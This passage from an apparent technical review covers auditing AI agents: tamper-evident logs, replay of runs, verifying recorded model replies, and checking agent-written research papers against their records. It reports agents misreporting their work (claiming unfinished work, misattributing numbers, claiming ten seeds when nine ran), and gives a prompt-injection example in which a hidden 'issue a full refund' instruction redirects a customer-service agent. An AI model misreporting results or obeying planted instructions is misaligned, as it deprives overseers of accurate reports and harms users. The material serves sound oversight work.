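| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final event, because no later entry contained its hash.

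These results follow largely from the construction. An edit changes an event's hash, so a verifier that recomputes the hash and compares it with the committed one must find a mismatch, unless the software has a bug or someone has broken the hash function. The chain can't expose a fork, because each branch is internally consistent, but the second branch's roots differ from those already published. Like Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, this test therefore checks the software and doesn't estimate how much real misconduct an operator would detect. It also includes no cases of false or missing entries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

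The recorder's structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the fields returned only the relevant one. An operator could get this benefit without the cryptography.

### Where to keep the commitment

An operator has several alternatives to a blockchain.

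| Method | What it provides | Whom or what the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Entries that nobody can overwrite or delete | Whoever runs the storage |
| Timestamping service | A signed statement that a hash existed by a certain time | The service |
| Transparency log | An append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check | The log's operator, or independent witnesses |
| Public blockchain | A hash and a time in a shared public ledger | The network's continued operation and the permanence of its history |

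Write-once storage can preserve the log entries themselves. The other methods usually hold only hashes, so if the operator loses the log, the overseer can prove that a log existed but can't read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. This setup may not satisfy an outsider, because the operator often runs the storage too. Brömme makes the same point about any append-only log that the operator controls.

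A timestamping service adds the time to a hash of the log and signs both. This is simple and takes few resources. The signature shows that a particular version of the log existed by that time, but not that it was the only version.

Transparency logs address that problem by letting outsiders see the sequence of commitments. Engineers developed them to monitor the certificates that identify websites, and *Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to agents' actions. The log's operator could still show different versions to different people. One defence is to have independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric combines a witnessed log with a signature and a timestamp. It rejected all three kinds of tampering tested, but no independent verifier has yet tried its procedure for outside checks.

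The main advantage of a public blockchain is that the parties don't have to choose a trusted record-keeper in advance. This could help if one company's agent gave work to another's and the two companies later disagreed about who had authorised it. The overseer would still need to know which blockchain account belonged to the recorder and to get the entries from one of the companies. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test any other kind of anchor, so their experiment can't show that a blockchain works better than the alternatives.

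Most operators know in advance who will audit them, so a timestamping service or transparency log is probably the better choice for them. A small company could even email its auditor the latest root every hour.

The time of the commitment matters as much as the place. Suppose again that someone at the company types a tenth score into B's file a week after the run. If the log contains the hash of the original file and the auditor received the root on the third day, the auditor can detect the edit. But if the operator sent the first root only after the edit, the file, the log and the root would all match. The auditor should therefore expect roots on a fixed schedule and ask about any that arrive late.

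### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An agent's log can contain names, private messages or medical details that the operator later has to delete. Removing an entry from an ordinary hash chain would break the chain, just as tampering would. The operator can avoid this by chaining a hash of the content instead of the content itself.

Each row of the log in Kodathala's aiAuthZ holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash, the gateway's decision to allow or deny an action, and a hash of the content. The content is stored in separate encrypted fields, which the row's hash doesn't cover. To erase personal data, the software empties those fields, marks the row as redacted, and adds a new row to record the erasure. The old row's hash stays the same, so the chain still verifies. An overseer can still see that the agent requested an action and whether the gateway allowed it, but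 can no longer read the details. Until the content is erased, the overseer should also compare it with its hash, because checking the chain alone won't reveal a change to the encrypted fields.

Another way to erase content is to encrypt it and destroy the key, which makes any backup copies unreadable too. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events without revealing the rest. But it calculates each event's key from a key for the whole epoch. If the operator deletes only the event's key, anyone with the epoch's key can calculate it again. The operator has to destroy or replace both the epoch's key and the master secret that produces the epoch keys. An operator that expects requests to erase single events would do better to give each event an independent random key.

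The remaining hash can still be sensitive. If the content was short and predictable, such as a phone number, its hash might be enough to identify it. The operator can reduce this risk by hashing the content together with a random value and deleting that value along with the content. Because nobody can remove data from a public blockchain, Brömme recommends publishing only hashes or similar commitments there. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies European privacy law, since that depends partly on what the remaining data reveal.

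Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete whole events. They label each event, for example with an expiry date, and include the labels in the tree's hashes. The operator can then delete expired events and prove that it deleted no others.

### True entries and missing entries

A hash chain can show that an entry hasn't changed since someone committed to it, but not that the entry was true. If the harness had recorded a score of 74.1 for the run that crashed, the hashes and signatures would be just as valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check of the signature will reveal it. In a 2006 mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. quotes a similar caveat from Kelsey that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also treats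 a record's integrity and the adequacy of its content as independent properties.

A chain also can't show that the log is complete. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In the earlier example of training runs on an unrecorded second machine, these would be one history in which the agent used only the recorded machine and another in which it also used the second. The log, its hashes and the auditor's commitments are identical in both. Any test that uses only those records must give the same answer for both histories, so it can't establish that the log includes every run.

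Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The outside log gave the overseer a second account to compare with the first. For the invented run, the second account could be a computing cluster's own list of jobs, if the agent did all its training there.

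## Replaying an agent's run

An overseer who trusts that nobody has altered the record can read it or use it to rerun some of the work. The table lists four ways to do this, ordered by how much of the work runs live.

| Level | What runs again | What it can establish | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Nothing | What the record contains | The overseer's time |
| Replaying with recorded model outputs | The harness's code, and sometimes the agent's scripts and tools | Whether those programs, given the recorded replies, lead to the recorded results | Little computing, but the harness must have stored every reply |
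| Restoring a midpoint and continuing live | Everything after a chosen step, including the model | What the agent tends to do from there, and whether a change would alter it | A saved copy of the agent's files and context, and many new model calls |
| Re-executing everything | All of it | Whether a fresh attempt gets a similar result | About as much as the original run |

The more of the work runs live, the weaker the evidence about the original run.

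A replay that reuses the recorded model outputs can also reuse the recorded tool results, or it can run the tools again in a copy of the original environment. Reusing both tests only the code that connects the steps. Running the tools again also tests their results, but any difference between the copy and the original environment can then affect the outcome.

### Why the same prompt can get different replies

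A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software around the model uses these scores to pick a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

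The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

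A model can give different replies to the same request because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The software splits up its long sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the amount of other traffic can change the last digits of a logit. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. People often attribute the variation to the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a model uses to produce text normally add their numbers in a fixed order, and the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

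If an agent generates a different word, it may run a different command. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 50 times on each of two programming tasks at temperature zero. On the task involving SymPy, a mathematics library, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck repeating tool calls and text. One run produced nearly eight times the average amount of text. No run got stuck on the other task, but the standard deviation of text length was still 43% of the average.

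### What deterministic inference has changed

The GPU carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, with a small program called a kernel. A batch-invariant kernel adds its numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with these kernels, up from 26 without them.

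Developers of the software that serves models soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, a widely used serving engine, by 34% on average. Users can also set a seed for each request, so replies repeat even at temperatures above zero. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for the vLLM engine, lists dozens of models that work with vLLM's deterministic mode, including the large DeepSeek-V3, but still labels the mode beta.

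On a shared server, making one customer's request deterministic can slow down other customers' requests. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of this slowdown by padding each batch to a repeatable size, which lets the server keep using most of its faster kernels.

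Besides batch size, a server may vary how it splits a long prompt into chunks or whether it reuses intermediate results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore set a stricter standard, which requires that with a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and seed produce logits that are identical to the last bit, however the server schedules the work. They tested four configurations of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. Three of the four passed every comparison with one Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with a Gemma model. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the chosen token, but it shows that these modes don't yet guarantee an identical reply. Qin and colleagues designed their own engine, Vosti, together with machine-checked proofs, and its logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.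 It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either engine's normal mode.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can make a model call repeatable if it records the engine's version, the hardware, the settings and the seed. A company that buys access to a model usually can't control these. Clocks, websites and databases also change between runs, even when model calls are repeatable. For replay, storing each reply is simpler and works with any model.

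### Deterministic code and stored results

Durable-execution software, which Prakash described as a way for agents to survive crashes, already stores replies like this. Temporal is one of the main products of this kind, and its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains how it works. The developer divides a job into two parts. The workflow must be deterministic code, meaning the same input always produces the same commands in the same order. Anything that depends on the outside world, such as a web request or a model call, goes into an "Activity", a narrower use of the word than W3C's. Temporal's server keeps a history of when each Activity started and finished and what it returned.

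In Temporal's example, a workflow for a pizza order adds up the prices, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. If the machine fails after the lookup, another machine runs the workflow from the beginning. When the code reaches the distance lookup, Temporal finds the matching entry in the history and returns the stored answer without making a new request. Once the code gets past the end of the history, it runs live again.

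Replay fails if the workflow itself contains anything random. In a second example, the code draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay, it draws 14 and goes straight to the next Activity. The history has a timer at that point, so the new commands don't match it and the replay can't continue.

An agent can follow the rule even though a model chooses its steps. Once the model's replies are stored, the code around them can be deterministic, so the harness makes the same tool call when given the same reply. *Building durable agents with Temporal and AI SDK by Vercel* (Herrera, 2026) describes an add-on that automatically turns every model call into an Activity. Developers still have to turn tools that contact outside services into Activities themselves.

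An overseer can also use this matching to test whether the record was edited. If someone changed a stored reply so that it requested a different tool, the replay should stop at the mismatch. The test would miss an edit that changed only the wording of the final report, because every command would still match.

A long agent run can exceed the limits on its history. Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits* sets a maximum of 51,200 events or 50 megabytes. Each Activity adds at least three events, so an agent that called its model every five seconds would reach the event limit within a day. If each call also stored a full 400-kilobyte prompt, the history would reach the size limit after 125 calls. An operator would have to divide the run among several histories and store the long prompts elsewhere.

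### What "it replayed" means

AppWorld is a simulated set of phone, email, music and payment apps that researchers use to test agents. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs. In each run, the model had written code step by step to operate the apps. Liu and Lu ran this code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, so they needed no new model calls.

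A replay counted as successful only if two separate attempts both reproduced the text the code had printed, the changes to 12 databases, and the task checker's verdict, with its counts of passed and failed tests. With the settings declared for the original runs, including a random seed set at the start, 42 of the 71 runs replayed successfully. Also resetting the random-number generator to that seed before every step raised the number to 68.

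Most of this difference came from unimportant text. Of the 29 runs that failed with the declared settings, 25 first went wrong where the program printed a login token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu let these 25 runs continue, 24 ended with the right databases and verdict, and one never finished. The other four printed the right text and got the right verdict, but their databases differed. The number of successful replays therefore depended on whether Liu and Lu compared printed text, databases or verdicts.

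| What had to match | Successful replays, declared settings | Successful replays, generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap between the two methods shrinks from 26 runs to four, and then to none. The lower rows are one run short because one run never finished. "It replayed" could describe any of these results, so an overseer needs to know what was compared. Comparing only verdicts would have missed the four runs with different databases, where the phone app's records differed, including users and text messages.

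Even the strictest comparison missed a difference between the random-number generators in two replays. One 65-step run passed every check with both methods, and the contents of its databases were the same. Liu and Lu then added an identical password-reset request as one more step in each replay. Both replays printed the same response but stored different reset codes, because their generators had reached different positions. The codes matched when Liu and Lu first set both generators to the same position.

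The same run had logged in 20 times. All 20 logins produced the same login token in the original run and in the replay with resets, but they produced 20 different tokens in the replay with the declared settings. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out using the latest token and then tried to create a playlist using the first one. The music app rejected the request when the two tokens were the same and created the playlist when they were different. An overseer could have used either replay to confirm the original result, but continuing from the last step would have produced different behaviour in each.

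All 71 runs came from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in an old version of AppWorld. Current agents write different code and work for much longer, so the figures of 42 and 68 don't predict how often their runs would replay. Only 4 of the 24 runs with 20 or more steps replayed successfully with the declared settings, but these longer runs also tended to log in repeatedly, so length may not be the cause of the failures. In a small check on another benchmark, 12 runs by a different model all replayed without a discrepancy. Hidden random state comes more from the environment than from the model, and newer models don't remove it.

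*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests deciding before a run which properties of its result matter to whoever uses it next, and treats two results as equivalent if those properties match. In the invented comparison of training methods, the properties could be each run's score, its exit status and the number of completed seeds per method. A missing score would then count as a failure, but a different expiry time in a login message would not.

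### Rerunning part of a recorded run

A developer who has fixed a faulty tool may want to know whether the fix would have prevented a past accident. Replaying the whole run from the record can't show this, because the faulty tool's old result is replayed too. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a more selective method called cut-point replay. Developers mark each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route through the program, and the software saves the input and output each time the agent passes one. During replay, some of these points run live with new code while the rest return their recorded outputs.

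One example is a trading agent that misread a dollar amount as a number of shares. The customer asked to sell about $1,000 worth of stock, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In the replay, the record supplies the model's original mistaken order and the trading tool runs live. The old tool makes the sale again, while a version with a spending cap blocks it. The developer can rerun this test after every later change to the code.

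Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. In all six, the tests failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired one and a harmless rewording. The team then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison, to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through again. Of the other 141, 110 had no effect on the single input in the recording, so no test using that recording could have detected them. A test that took every output from the recording detected none of the changes, because it never ran the changed tool.

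Recording took 23 microseconds each time the agent passed a marked point, and 20 full replays were identical. But simple deterministic programs replaced the models, so this result shows that the replay software works but provides little evidence about live models. The six agents also had only three steps each. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the software can't detect some changes in the order of calls, and that an unmarked call will run live without warning. A tool that reads hidden state, such as a clock or a database, may also behave differently in a replay even when given the same recorded input.

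Restoring a run to a midpoint and letting the model continue from there can help the overseer find the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing the hidden instruction "issue a full refund". The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent committed to it one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

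Shah's software restores the exact state before a step, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue live. It does this many times to estimate how often the bad outcome still occurs. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation, or switch to a different model.

Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. If the agent greets the customer, reads the message and then decides on the refund, repeating the greeting also repeats the refund decision, which may come out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose repetition still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome, after which choosing again no longer fixes the run.

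This rule doesn't work well when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the outcome is bad only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. The probability of a bad outcome is then:

- 100% if both steps stay as they were
- 30% if one stays as it was and the model repeats the other
- 9% if the model repeats both

Keeping both original steps instead of repeating them raises the probability by 91 percentage points. To divide this increase between the steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. Adding step 1 first raises the probability from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Adding it second raises the probability from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. Step 1 gets the average, 45.5 points, and step 2 gets the same.

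Shah tested the software on small artificial models with known causes. In a test with these probabilities, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps, close to the correct 0.455 each, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third. In another test, it identified the one step that mattered. These tests check the method but don't show how well it would find causes in a real agent's long run. The demonstrations used imitation tools with repeatable results, and Shah leaves out real tools with side effects.

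### Actions that nobody can replay

If the original agent sent an email, a replay with recorded results doesn't send it again. The overseer can examine the email and the service's response, but can't tell from the replay whether the recipient read it or what they would have done without it. Restoring the run to a midpoint is riskier because the operator can restore the agent's files but can't unsend the email, and the agent might send another if it continues live. Chawla and Koul recommend using a sandbox for any destructive tool that runs live.

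Recovery after a crash can repeat an action too. Suppose a tool emails a customer and the machine fails before Temporal stores the result. By default Temporal tries again, so the customer gets two emails even if the history shows only one completed Activity. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* recommends designing these calls so that a second attempt has no further effect, for instance by attaching a unique key so the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. A developer can also allow only one attempt, but then the action might not happen at all.

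A website may have changed since the agent read it, and the agent itself may have changed it. Saved copies cover only the pages that the agent opened, so an agent that resumes live from the middle of the run may need information that is no longer available.

In laboratory work, the agent may have used up or altered a sample. An overseer can replay the analysis from the instrument's data files, but has to repeat the experiment with new material to check the measurement itself. If the two measurements disagree, the original may have been wrong or the samples may have differed.

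Mandl and colleagues suggest that when nobody can reverse an action or compensate for it, the check may have to come before the action. For example, a person could approve an order for chemicals before the agent sends it.

### Checking that a model wrote a recorded reply

Replay reuses the recorded model outputs without checking them, so if someone had altered a reply before the harness saved it, the replay would use the altered version. Someone with the model's weights can test whether the model would have written the recorded reply.

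Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this without requiring an exact match. Many serving engines choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total:

```
total(token) = logit(token) + temperature × noise(seed, token)
```

A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise. They give the model the original prompt and the recorded reply, then at every position calculate the totals and check whether the recorded token has the highest total. This takes less computing than generating the reply, because the model can process all the positions together.

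In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures the gap between its total and that of the token the verifier prefers. If the preferred token has a total of 12.31 and the recorded one has 12.30, rounding could explain the difference, but a recorded token with a total of 7 would be suspicious. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps distinguished the proper model almost perfectly from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Smaller differences, such as a slightly higher temperature, were harder to detect when the original and the check used different kinds of GPU.

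The method is better at detecting a substituted model than a small edit. Karvonen and colleagues note that a single token rarely contains enough evidence for a reliable decision, so changing "nine" to "ten" in a long reply might go undetected. If the harness saved the original reply and sent its hash to an auditor, comparing hashes would be a better test for small edits.

A provider that is free to pick the seed could also generate a hundred genuine replies and save the most convenient one, which would still pass the replay check. *Sable* (2026) prevents the provider from choosing a convenient seed by calculating it from the prompt, the settings, a commitment to the model's weights, and a random number from the customer. A customer could still send the same request repeatedly with new random numbers, and the overseer would need the provider's request list to find the other attempts.

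In some other checks, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this fingerprint doesn't show that the model chose the words. Someone could write any text, run it through the right model, and save a valid fingerprint.

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model this way. Only the provider of a closed model, or someone the provider trusts, has the weights, but the provider could supply a cryptographic proof that a reply came from weights it had committed to. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Among newer designs, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers models with up to 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the calculations, but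 leaves open whether its allowance for rounding could permit different tokens. *Sable* also proves that the model stopped where it should have, so a provider can't cut off the end of a reply.

### The invented run at each level

In the invented case, an overseer who reads the trace can find nine scores for B and one crash. This may take minutes with a good query, or much longer if the overseer has to search through three days of unsorted logs.

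Suppose the overseer then replays the run with recorded model outputs. The averaging script runs again on the recorded scores and prints 71.0 and 74.1, and the harness receives the agent's last reply, which includes the false claim of "ten seeds". Every command, file and word matches the original, so the replay also reproduces the mistake.

A cut-point replay can find the mistake if it runs the averaging script live, with the added check that each method has ten scores, and takes everything else from the record.

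To find out why the agent made the mistake, the overseer could restore the prompt from just before the report and have the model write the report 20 times. Suppose 17 of the new reports say "ten seeds". The overseer then adds the line "B, seed 7: crashed" to the prompt and asks for 20 more reports, and only two say "ten seeds". That would suggest that the agent made the claim because it had lost track of the crash. The test would take 40 model calls and no new training. It shows how the model tends to respond to that prompt, but it doesn't prove why the model wrote the original report. The evidence is even weaker if the provider has since replaced the model.

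Rerunning the whole comparison would take about three more days. Rerunning only seed 7 of B would take far less time, but the crash might not happen again even with the same seed and software, because the order of some GPU operations can vary between training runs. LMSYS had to change several settings to make its training repeatable. The overseer could train B with ten new seeds to see how often it fails. But if B crashes in one run out of ten on average, there is still a 35% chance that all ten will finish. Ten clean runs would therefore be weaker evidence that B is stable than an error log showing that the original crash came from a full disk.

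## Checking an agent's claims against the record

A replay reproduces the agent's false sentence along with everything else, so the overseer also has to compare each claim in the report with the part of the record it describes. In the invented case, this means comparing one sentence with twenty training runs. But a paper by a research agent can contain hundreds of numbers, and few overseers have time to trace them all by hand. Several teams have therefore measured how often such claims are wrong and how many of them software can check.

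### How 135 agent-written papers failed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) collects 15 open research problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. Each problem extends an existing paper in a direction nobody had published on, as far as the problem's author knew. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every problem and submitted it with their code and logs. They had no time limit, and the harness could restart an agent up to five times to have it review its work.

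The scientists helped set yes-or-no criteria for each problem. Some concern integrity, such as whether the paper's numbers trace to the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged every paper four times, and a paper passed the integrity check only if it met every integrity criterion in at least three of the four judgments. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra had written 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

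Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented results as calculated by a program when the agent had typed them into it.

One of the agents, Claude Fable 5, did check its work, but against the wrong list. It had planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. As with B's missing seed, an overseer could find the gap only by comparing the results with the original plan.

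The number of passes depends partly on the judge. For *Beyond fabrication*, another team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, and the two judges disagreed about eight papers. The team didn't determine which judge was right. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's high marks for its own papers.

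### Real numbers in the wrong place

The same team looked at which integrity criteria the papers failed. Papers failed the criterion for matching the code in 52% of cases, the one for traceable numbers in 38%, and the one for typed-in results in 1%. GPT-6 Astra's explanations include a real version of the invented case, a paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine. Another paper claims 400 passes through the training data when the logs record 320.

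To find out where the wrong numbers came from, the researchers compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The researchers traced 158 of these to the right source, and the other 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were misattributions, meaning real values from the files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in them. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that misattribution accounts for 81% of unsupported numbers.

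| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| A method's error, 0.045 | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A new method's score, 0.9992 | The older method used for comparison |
| An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A timer that read 1.57 seconds |

The invented agent would have made the same kind of mistake if it had reported seed 6's score of 74.3 as the average for method B.

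The files can show where a number came from, but not why the agent used it. The agent may not have made up the six numbers without a source. Some were quoted from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them. The 47 misattributions were not necessarily accidental, since an agent benefits from crediting its own method with another method's better score.

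Two members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, five labels changed, all towards misattribution. The study may therefore undercount misattribution slightly. It also covers only one benchmark, and agents in other fields might invent numbers more often.

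An operator can prevent many of these errors by having a program insert values from the result files into the report, so that the agent doesn't retype them. Someone still has to check that the program reads the right row.

### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In this study, this search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, mainly because misattributed numbers do appear in the files.

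The files also hold so many numbers that a wrong reported number often matches one of them by chance. The researchers took 1,351 reported numbers and raised each by seven units in its last decimal place, so that 0.8749 became 0.8756. The search found a match for 88% of the altered numbers.

### Three tests for one number

The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It is an ordinary program with no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. The checker extracts every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It stores each one with the nearby text or, for numbers in tables, with the row label, column heading and caption. It then lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels. This list leaves out code, notes and the paper itself, because a number the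 agent typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

In one of the study's worked examples, a physics paper reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The value match finds two recorded numbers that round to 0.8749, one of which is 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The checker ignores matches in long lists of raw data because reported results rarely come from them.

The context score measures how well the words around the claim match those in the recorded number's label and file path:

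```
score = shared words / (√(distinct words in the two together) × √(words around the claim))
```

Suppose a claim has nine distinct words around it and a label has four. If they share three words, they have ten distinct words in total, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. If they share only one, the total is 12 and the score is 0.10, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12. The entropy in the physics paper scored 0.38.

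The decoy test checks whether a wrong number would have done just as well. The checker repeats the first two steps with ten nearby values, from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and calculates:

```
p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11
```

The checker certifies the claim only if p is 0.1 or less, so the reported value has to beat all ten decoys. In that case p is 1/11, or 0.09, but failing to beat just one decoy raises it to 0.18. The entropy beat all ten, so the checker certified it, and the human annotator also judged it traceable.

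Most of the checker's protection against misattribution comes from the context score. With the first two tests alone, the checker accepted 103 of the 211 results, of which 95 were traceable. With the decoy test added, it accepted 85, of which 78 were traceable, so it covered fewer results and was no more accurate. But the decoy test also cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. The test is therefore most useful against an agent that invents numbers, which was rare in this sample.

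### The checker and a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written instructions and the three recorded numbers that best matched each claim. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Accepted and traceable | Traceable but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
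| Search for the number | 127 | 94 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 3 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 43 |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 | 43 |

The model missed only three traceable results, but across all 211 results it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. The two work well together because they make different mistakes. In the 129 results, requiring both to accept a claim removed five of the six unsupported numbers that the checker had certified, and none of the traceable ones. With only 52 accepted claims, though, the true accuracy of the combination could be as low as 90%.

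The checker missed some traceable numbers because they were in sentences that reported several results, so most of the surrounding words concerned something else. It missed others because they came from large grids of similar results, where a decoy could score just as well. Descriptive labels would help with the first problem by giving the checker more words to match. For example, the hypothetical agent could save its result as `mean_test_score_method_B` instead of `result_2`.

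The researchers ran the checker on all 135 papers. It finished and found numbers to check in 99, and very large result files caused most of the failures in the other 36. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 14%, although GPT-6 Astra had given its papers high marks for integrity. This may be because GPT-6 Astra had only two or three criteria per paper about traceable numbers, and so checked mainly the headline results, which an agent could get right while being careless with the rest.

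### A paper with 200 numbers

The 99 papers contained an average of 147 numbers that the checker could test. Suppose an overseer has a longer paper with 200 such numbers. At the rates from the study's held-out sample, the checker would certify 23% of them, or 46. Two to four of those would probably be wrong. The other 154 would go to people, who would find that about 88 were traceable and 66 were not.

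If a person needed three minutes for each number, the checker would cut the work from ten hours to just under eight. The overseer could also have a language model sort the remaining 154. Among numbers the checker had not certified, those the model judged traceable were in fact traceable 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which numbers people should look at first, but not for skipping the review. These rates come from only 60 results in eight papers, so the rates for a real paper could differ widely.

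If the overseer treated all 154 uncertified numbers as false, more than half of those judgments would be wrong. The checker's failure to verify a claim is therefore not evidence that the claim is false. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audit four research systems, one of which they built, and count confirmed mismatches between a claim and its evidence separately from cases where the records were insufficient to decide. In 344 checks on the three systems they did not build, they confirmed 14 mismatches and could not decide 172 cases. Counting both as errors would give an error rate of 54%, but the team confirmed errors in only 4% of the checks.

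Overseers shouldn't accept unverified claims by default either, because an agent could then avoid scrutiny by keeping fewer records. They can ask for the missing file and decline to rely on the claim until they get it.

### Claims about method

In the invented report, the checker would test the 3.1 points but skip "ten seeds". It ignores whole numbers because most are counts, labels or years. Searching for a ten would also help little, because the number probably appears throughout the agent's files.

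*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) matches each type of claim to the evidence it needs. A citation needs a real publication that contains what the paper attributes to it, and a number needs a recorded output. A claim about method needs code that implements it, and a conclusion needs other claims that support it. For example, "B beats A by 3.1 points" is a conclusion from two averages, while "averaged over ten seeds" is mainly a claim about method.

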